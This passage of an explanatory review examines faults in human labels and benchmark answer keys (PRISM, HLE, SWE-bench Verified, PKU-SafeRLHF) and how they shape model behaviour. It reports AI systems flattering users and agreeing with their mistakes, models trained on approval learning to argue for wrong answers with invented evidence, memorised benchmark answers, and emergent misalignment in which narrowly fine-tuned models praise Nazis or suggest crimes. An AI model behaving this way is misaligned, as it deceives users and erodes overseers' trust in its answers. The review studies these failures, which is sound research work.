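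Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence is 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. When the prompt was "Hello", one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference. All 25 concerned pleasantries or plain facts.

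They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These are the researchers' interpretations of other people's scores. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't show how often people give an identical reply the same score.

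### Do similar prompts call for similar scores?

The rates in the table are evidence of inconsistency only if replies to similar prompts deserve similar scores, and in PRISM they often don't. Participants first rated up to four replies to the same prompt, each from a different model, and then two replies from their favourite model at every later turn. A participant who gave a good reply 90 and a bad one 40 was expressing a preference, which is not inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had both identical prompts and identical replies.

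The median rate of 56.4% probably comes from a different set of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent, which is much closer to the median than the 19.9% in the table. Because of how PRISM works, many of these pairs probably compare different replies.

Even scores for identical replies may not show whether a person's preferences are stable over time, because at later turns participants saw two samples from one model together, and the samples could be identical. One person scored two identical replies to a thank-you message 100 and 50. The replies may have appeared side by side, and the person may have lowered one score only to mark a choice.

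The 673 pairs of ratings from PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one of these pairs, one prompt asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about teenagers. According to the counts in their appendix, about 219 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points. In about 106 of these, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. Nearly half of the apparent inconsistency was therefore what the researchers would expect from a careful annotator.

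The three remaining pairs of prompts are a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to boost its power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Different values can hardly explain that gap. But even these pairs aren't perfectly matched. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its counterpart asks for detailed steps and leaves out that condition.

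Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation expected in a random group of that person's scores.

An annotator who scores every prompt about self-harm 90 and every prompt about privacy 20 has a ratio of 0 on those themes and looks consistent. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones within each theme could have a ratio near 1, the same as someone who scores at random.

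The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took their majority label. When they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of everyone, the label flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it flipped on 11. Adding these gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. They also say that filtering shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but this is the gap between the two halves' mean ratings. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

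The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful on average, so filtering makes the labels stricter. It would make them more accurate only if the ratio measures reliability, which is doubtful.

Repeating items exactly would be a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats, and estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 order. If annotators have weak preferences, more labels can still measure them. If they have none, as is likely with greetings, the developer should leave the item out. More specific questions may help when annotators can see a reply in two ways. For example, they could say separately whether the answer about Kanye West is balanced and whether it answers the question. Modelling groups of annotators separately would not help, because the disagreement is within each person.

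### Errors that annotators share

Repeated items and agreement statistics can't reveal an error that every annotator makes every time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone causes such errors. The researchers told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, hid these instructions from crowd workers, and asked the workers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

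Crowd workers underestimated factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Complex language had a weaker effect. It made answers seem less repetitive than they were, but it didn't significantly change how many factual errors the workers reported. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers, so the workers may have underrated the accuracy of those answers.

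More assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). This doesn't show that the tone caused the higher marks, since better answers may sound more confident.

The usual quality checks would not have caught the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 after correction for chance, which Hosking and colleagues call good. The researchers also included answers to a different question. The workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgement of everything else.

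Length can mislead annotators in a similar way. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Later work on Stack Exchange votes, described above, found that reward models relied heavily on length early in training. This alone doesn't prove that voters were wrong, because a longer answer is often more complete. Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length out of PRISM by telling every model to use 50 words or fewer, but a developer that wants detailed answers can't set such a limit.

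To find such an error, researchers can show annotators two versions of an answer with the same facts but a different tone or length. If annotators consistently report more factual errors in one version, the tone or length is biasing them. The same method would detect a preference for flattery. Adding annotators would only repeat the error, and modelling groups separately would not help if every group shares it. Telling annotators to ignore the tone may help a little, but people who don't know the right answer have little else to go by. Having a specialist check the facts separately, before anyone gives an overall score, would work better.

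### Should developers average disagreement away?

Ghafouri and colleagues oppose treating all disagreement as noise, but they also set out the case for averaging judgements. Current training methods seem to work well in practice, and many inconsistencies may cancel out over a large dataset. More elaborate reward models can also allow for differences between annotators and between items. An unstable preference can still be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on that as a weak preference for A. A chatbot also has to give an anonymous user one answer, so somebody must combine the judgements at some point.

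The main objection to averaging labels is that it hides who disagreed and how strongly. A prompt can have a mean harm rating of 50 because everyone gave it 50, or because half gave it 0 and half gave it 100. A brief caution might be enough in the first case, but in the second the model may need to ask what the user intends. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn about those objections. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging is a policy choice. It can produce a clinical standard that no psychiatrist holds, on questions where mistakes can be fatal.

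But preserving every objection also has drawbacks. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the system flags anything that one of these groups considers unsafe. Their rules can only mark a reply as unsafe, so each addition makes the system stricter. It could refuse requests that most people find harmless, and it could preserve mistakes, such as those of the annotators who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's.

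Averaging labels does little harm when clearer instructions or asking the annotators again would resolve the disagreement. When the disagreement persists, the developer has to decide whose judgement to follow, and for what purpose. A crisis helpline might reasonably give more weight to psychiatrists who share its approach, as Jafari and colleagues suggest, and send the most disputed cases to a person. Keeping each annotator's label alongside the combined one adds almost no expense and leaves these options open, since a developer can't recover individual judgements from an average.

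## Errors in expert-written tests

When experts disagree about a training label, the developer can keep both opinions, but a test question usually has a single answer key, often written by one expert. Every model is marked against that key, so if it is wrong, a model loses a mark for answering correctly.

### How a question gets into a test

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, ran it with Scale AI. According to their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

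Each author wrote a question, an answer and a detailed solution. Before the author could submit them, a program tested the question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Authors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

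Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. They also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had learned the public ones. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint) didn't require reviewers to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is rarely enough to solve a graduate-level problem, so for many questions the question's author was probably the only person who had worked out the answer.

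A safer procedure would have a second specialist answer each question without seeing the answer key. If the two answers differed, the specialists would have to resolve the difference before anyone ran the test on a model. This costs much more than having someone read each question to check that it is clear.

### Why filtering raises the error rate

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the developer removes every question on which a model's answer matches the key. The model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. The model matches a wrong key only if it makes the same mistake as the specialist. If that happens twice, 48 of the 50 faulty questions remain. The finished test has 238 questions, and 20% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% before filtering.

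| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 48 | 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 48 | 20% |
| 90% | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is 95% accurate, the specialists would have to make fewer than three mistakes per 1,000 questions to keep the final error rate below 5%.

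HLE's filter passed about 19% of attempts. If it passed every question with a wrong answer key, an error rate of 3% among attempts would have risen to 16% among the questions that passed. This estimate is rough, because some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, and reviewers later rejected many of the questions that passed. Even so, fairly careful authors could have produced a test with many wrong keys.

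Repeatedly revising a question can introduce errors. If a question is too easy, its author can change it until the models fail. The models may then fail because the problem is harder or because the author accidentally left out an assumption that the answer depends on, and the author sees the same result in both cases.

### How many HLE answers are wrong?

The best-known outside review came from FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for research. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent specialists. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted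 share at 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

HLE's organisers replied that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the question. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Both that method and its result are close to FutureHouse's. The organisers also pointed out that some questions draw on an author's own experiments, which other people can't look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

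This reply explains a good part of the difference, but 18% is still nearly one answer in five. Answers that rest on the authors' own experiments are also a problem for the test, because if only the author can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether it is rare knowledge or a mistake.

The organisers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of answers in the whole public set. Students from leading American universities solved a sample of questions, then discussed each suspected error with the authors and organisers until they all agreed. After removing or revising questions of the kinds that had caused problems, the organisers repeated the audit on a new sample. Each round covered 200 questions according to the published paper, or 300 according to Phan and colleagues. With 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 10% or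 as high as 20%. Both sides have an interest in the result, since Scale sells expert-written data and FutureHouse develops the kind of agent that found the errors.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole test. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, and several models tried each question eight times. Staff at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, made the final decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. In total, 668 questions were approved unchanged, 1,143 were corrected and 689 were left uncertain.

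More than 668 questions had correct answers, because many corrections concerned a fault in notation or the author's written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The uncertain questions include many in engineering and the humanities that the reviewers couldn't settle.

The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on all text questions. If the other text questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text questions (9.95/38.0). The same calculation for four other models gives the same share.

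One of the wrong keys concerned speculative decoding, a method in which a draft model proposes each token and a target model decides whether to accept it. The question asked how often this happens when the same model plays both parts. The probability of acceptance is

min(1, P_target/P_draft)

The two probabilities are equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The author had answered "less than 1" because the hardware can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. A model that correctly applied the theory would have lost the mark.

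Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. Models taking HLE must give a confidence level with each answer, so a correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as a confident error if the key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 45 to 36.

However, the rise in scores may partly reflect how Zhai and colleagues found the errors. They used models' answers to flag suspicious answer keys, so they were more likely to notice a wrong key that differed from the models' answers than one that matched them. Correcting the first kind raises scores, while correcting the second lowers them.

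HLE's organisers have also corrected the original test. They paid people to report errors after its release, and they plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

### Tests that reject working programs

In programming, the answer key is often a set of automatic tests. Each task in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade its work. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of these tasks reviewed by three engineers each and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

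Three reviews did not catch all the faults in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious problems in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%).

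In 49 of these tasks, the checks were too narrow. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the checks required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working program that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the checks were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its checks also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

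The Decoder wrongly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among these for the same reason that they survive a filter. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Tests that accept incorrect programs would be more likely to appear in those unaudited tasks, since models usually pass them.

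The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have had a competitive reason to retire a test on which rivals did well. That is possible, but OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, including evidence against its own model.

### Using models to find wrong keys

Models can help reviewers decide which answer keys to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and rechecked the key for every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. This turned up two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. The other rechecked questions had correct keys, so a question that every model fails is a reason to check its key, but not proof that the key is wrong.

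Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to check MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which leading models already score above 90%. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and examined 69 on which the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases and the models' answer was right in 61, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

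That is a very good record for the models, but the 63 errors, about 1.2% of the questions, are a minimum. The method can't find a wrong answer in the key if the models agree with it, and it will miss many if the models disagree with one another. It is therefore better at finding random mistakes by the people who wrote the key than misconceptions that models have learned from people.

### How wrong keys change scores

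Suppose a share e of a test's keys are wrong. A model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly and matches a share m of the wrong keys. Its score is

score = (1 - e)a + em

A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 - e. By the estimates above, this ceiling is about 85% for HLE and 99% for the MMLU questions that Yue and Vance checked. For SWE-bench Verified, it is about 84% if all 82 faulty tasks are impossible to pass honestly.

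When a model scores close to the highest mark a flawed test allows, most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the test. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers 95% of the other questions correctly will fail about 19% of the test, and the wrong answers in the key will account for more than three-quarters of those failures. Developers who study the failures to decide what data to buy next could spend a lot of money teaching the model to repeat the key's mistakes.

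Wrong answer keys can also put models in the wrong order. On a test of 100 questions with 15 wrong keys, model A might answer all 85 sound questions correctly and score 85. Model B might answer only 75 of them correctly but score 87, because its training data included the answer key and it matches 12 of the wrong answers. A lead smaller than the share of questions with wrong keys could come entirely from those questions, so it means little unless we know how the models answered them.

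This is the worst case, and small differences in score are more informative when no model has had access to the answer key. Correcting HLE did not change the order of the seven models whose scores Zhai and colleagues list, although it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

A score above the ceiling suggests that the model has seen the answer key, but the auditors may instead have overestimated the number of errors, or the model may share the author's misconception. If the model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public answers.

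A model may also have learned the answers even if its score does not exceed the ceiling. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

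Faulty tasks can have a large effect on a score. A model that passes 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%. If 31 of those passes are on the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 369 of the other 418, or 88%. If none are, it solved 400 of the 418, or 96%. So of two models with the same score, one could have made 49 real mistakes and the other 18.

### Tests of dangerous abilities and safe behaviour

In a test of a dangerous ability, wrong answers in the key can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model scores 80% on a set of questions about handling dangerous viruses. If the key is wrong for a quarter of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 75%, and the developer never adds the safeguards. Basing the threshold on human specialists' scores would help, since specialists who answer correctly lose marks on the same questions. But specialists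 who share the question writer's mistakes would gain marks on those questions, which would make the threshold too high.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as part of the company's work on measuring how well models can act autonomously, which OpenAI tracked as a risk. Scores understate that ability when checks reject working programs and overstate it when answers have leaked. The two errors may partly cancel out, but a developer can't count on that.

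In a safety test, errors in the answer key can give the more dangerous model the higher score. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a medical chatbot on 200 questions, and for 20 of them the key marks a confident answer recommending a harmful dose as correct. Version A answers 170 of the 180 correctly keyed questions safely and gives the careful answer to the 20 faulty ones, so it scores 85%. Version B answers only 160 of the 180 safely but gives the harmful answer to all 20 faulty ones, so it scores 90% and the developer releases it.

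Systematic errors like this are a realistic concern because many safety labels come from non-specialists. If a developer used the majority's labels from the DICES data as the answer key, a model that always agreed with the safety expert would lose marks on about a third of the conversations, mostly for being more cautious.

Tests of weapons knowledge or safe behaviour seem to have had no public audit comparable to those of HLE and SWE-bench Verified. HLE bans questions about weapons of mass destruction, so its audits provide little evidence of how accurate such questions are. Developers have good reasons to keep dangerous questions private, and OpenAI now recommends privately written tests for ordinary abilities too, since models can't easily learn the answers in advance. But outsiders could find the errors in HLE only because its questions were public.

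A developer could have its questions audited without making them public. It could give a random sample to several outside specialists, have them answer before they see the answer key, and publish the share of the key's answers they reject. The sample should include questions the model appears to have passed, because questions whose key rewards a harmful answer will rarely be among those it failed.

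## How faulty labels make trained models less safe

A faulty label makes a model dangerous only if it changes what training rewards, that change alters the model's behaviour, and the altered behaviour reaches users. Few experiments follow a label through all three steps, so researchers usually have to infer at least one of them.

### Safety labels that record something else

Developers use comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Safety training often assumes that the preferred answer in each pair is safe and the rejected one unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked this assumption in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the safety of each answer in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. It judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 6.6%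 of the HH-RLHF pairs. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

These figures make the labels look worse than they are. The published totals are enough to work out how the pairs divide:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
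| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators marked the safer of two answers, and in most pairs both were unsafe. A label that picks the safer of two unsafe answers can be correct, which may help explain why Cleanlab flagged so few errors in that dataset. Most HH-RLHF pairs contain two safe answers, so they teach a model little about safety, though their labels can still be correct. Kumar and colleagues' description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted" seems too strong, because the labels rank an unsafe answer above a safe one in only about 0.3% of pairs, and the judge's own mistakes could explain so few cases.

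HH-RLHF has more of these inverted pairs, roughly 900. Its annotators also often preferred the more helpful answer to the one safety training needs. For example, when a user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the annotator preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a refusal. That reply doesn't reveal the address, but training on the comparison still rewards willingness to help with the request.

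GPT-4o-mini matched human judgements on 93% of 200 answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it approved an answer that people considered unsafe. Its accuracy on the two datasets may differ, because the 200 answers came from the models that Kumar and colleagues later tested. If it made the same kind of mistake in the audit, some unsafe answers remain among the pairs it approved.

The effect on a trained model depends on how the developer uses the pairs. A reward model trained on pairs of harmful answers can learn which answer is less harmful, but those pairs contain no examples of a refusal being preferred. A developer who used the preferred PKU-SafeRLHF answers as demonstrations would train the model to imitate an unsafe answer about four times in five. Both effects are inferences, because Kumar and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs.

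They did train on BeaverTails, a related dataset that they consider noisier. Training a version of LLaMA-3-8B without its safety guardrails on about 7,400 of the filtered pairs reduced its rate of harmful answers on three safety tests from 92% to 22%. With about 36,000 pairs from BeaverTails, the rate was still 72%. BeaverTails also had many pairs per prompt, so label quality may not be the reason for the difference. Training one model on the filtered pairs and another on the same number drawn at random from the original datasets would be more informative.

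### Rewarding flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used those descriptions to fit a statistical model that predicted which answer the annotator chose. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

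Even a small preference can have a large effect once a developer trains a model on it. If flattering answers win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, a reward model will score them higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, so when two answers differ only in flattery, it will pick the flattering one every time. Real answers usually differ in other ways too, so this calculation can't be used to predict how sycophantic a trained model will be.

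Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The model scored a flattering answer, one that agreed with the user's mistake, above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than flattering answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, but they couldn't look anything up, and the flattering answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

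Training against the reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes, but it was already sycophantic before that stage. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy. So the experiments show that human comparisons can reward sycophancy, but not that they caused most of it in the finished model.

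A recent Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. It separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

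Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this signal weak, partly because many pairs were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. 59% is not negligible, but the gaps were often large where the user was right, and the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

The datasets also differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement would do harm. The gap in these cases was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing different annotators or instructions, or by giving more weight to comparisons in which the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of rebalancing but did not train a model on rebalanced human data.

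Researchers trained a small model with grading criteria that emphasised qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than that of a model trained with criteria that suppressed those qualities. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to have this effect, and qualities picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. This is evidence that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that most such rubrics do.

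### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

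OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

These labels came from users rather than hired annotators, and a thumbs-up may have accurately recorded what the user liked. The error was treating it as a sign that the answer was good for the user. A vendor could have checked every rating for carelessness or fraud and still delivered the same misleading ratings.

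OpenAI's usual checks relied on similar evidence. The results of its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's tests and reach the public. The role of the ratings is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Its conclusion is plausible because the company could see the training data and the rewards, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

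### Answers that persuade without being right

Besides flattering a user's existing beliefs, a model might learn to make its wrong answers more convincing to the people who label them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They had 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

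The readers judged two models, one trained against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests instead. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

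| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how persuasive the wrong answers were. With the second reading model, people did worse than chance.

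The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so programmers relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed them. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

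A later replication attempt, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiments. These problems weaken the seemingly strong evidence that ordinary human labels can train a model to mislead people. The code cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information it needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models were never given any of the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could not separate true arguments from false ones that sounded as good.

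The replicators repeated the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer language model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from using the full passages.

The replicators did not repeat the human study or either of the other two experiments. They found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text, but did not show how much this affected the result. They still accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, and dispute only how much this happens in ordinary training.

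The human results still show what can happen when a reward depends on persuasion alone. A similar situation arises outside faulty code when raters without medical training compare drug doses. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less when training rewarded true correctness. Giving annotators the sources and enough time to check them should therefore help, though it is unknown how much this would reduce the effect in a large commercial model.

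### Wrong examples whose effects spread

In the examples so far, the harm resembles the fault in the label, as when rewarding flattery produces more flattery. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that some faulty examples have much wider effects. They trained GPT-4o on programming tasks where the answer always contained a security weakness and never warned the user about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

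Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), an attempt to trace the behaviour to individual training examples, reports that neither had the same effect. The teaching comparison suggests that the apparent purpose of the insecure code mattered as well as its content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that ordinary bad advice can do the same. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had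 no such effect.

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This is a concern for anyone who buys expert answers, because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle mistakes. The difference may partly reflect the scoring, which excluded absurd replies as incoherent. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those replies.

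Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misbehaviour, but it doesn't fully explain why training on bad car advice strengthens the pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason the misbehaviour spreads as still contested. It also reports that insecure code leads more to control-seeking, and wrong advice more to directly harmful recommendations.

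A real batch of labels usually contains mostly good examples, so the share of bad ones matters. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and measured how often the answers were misaligned. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

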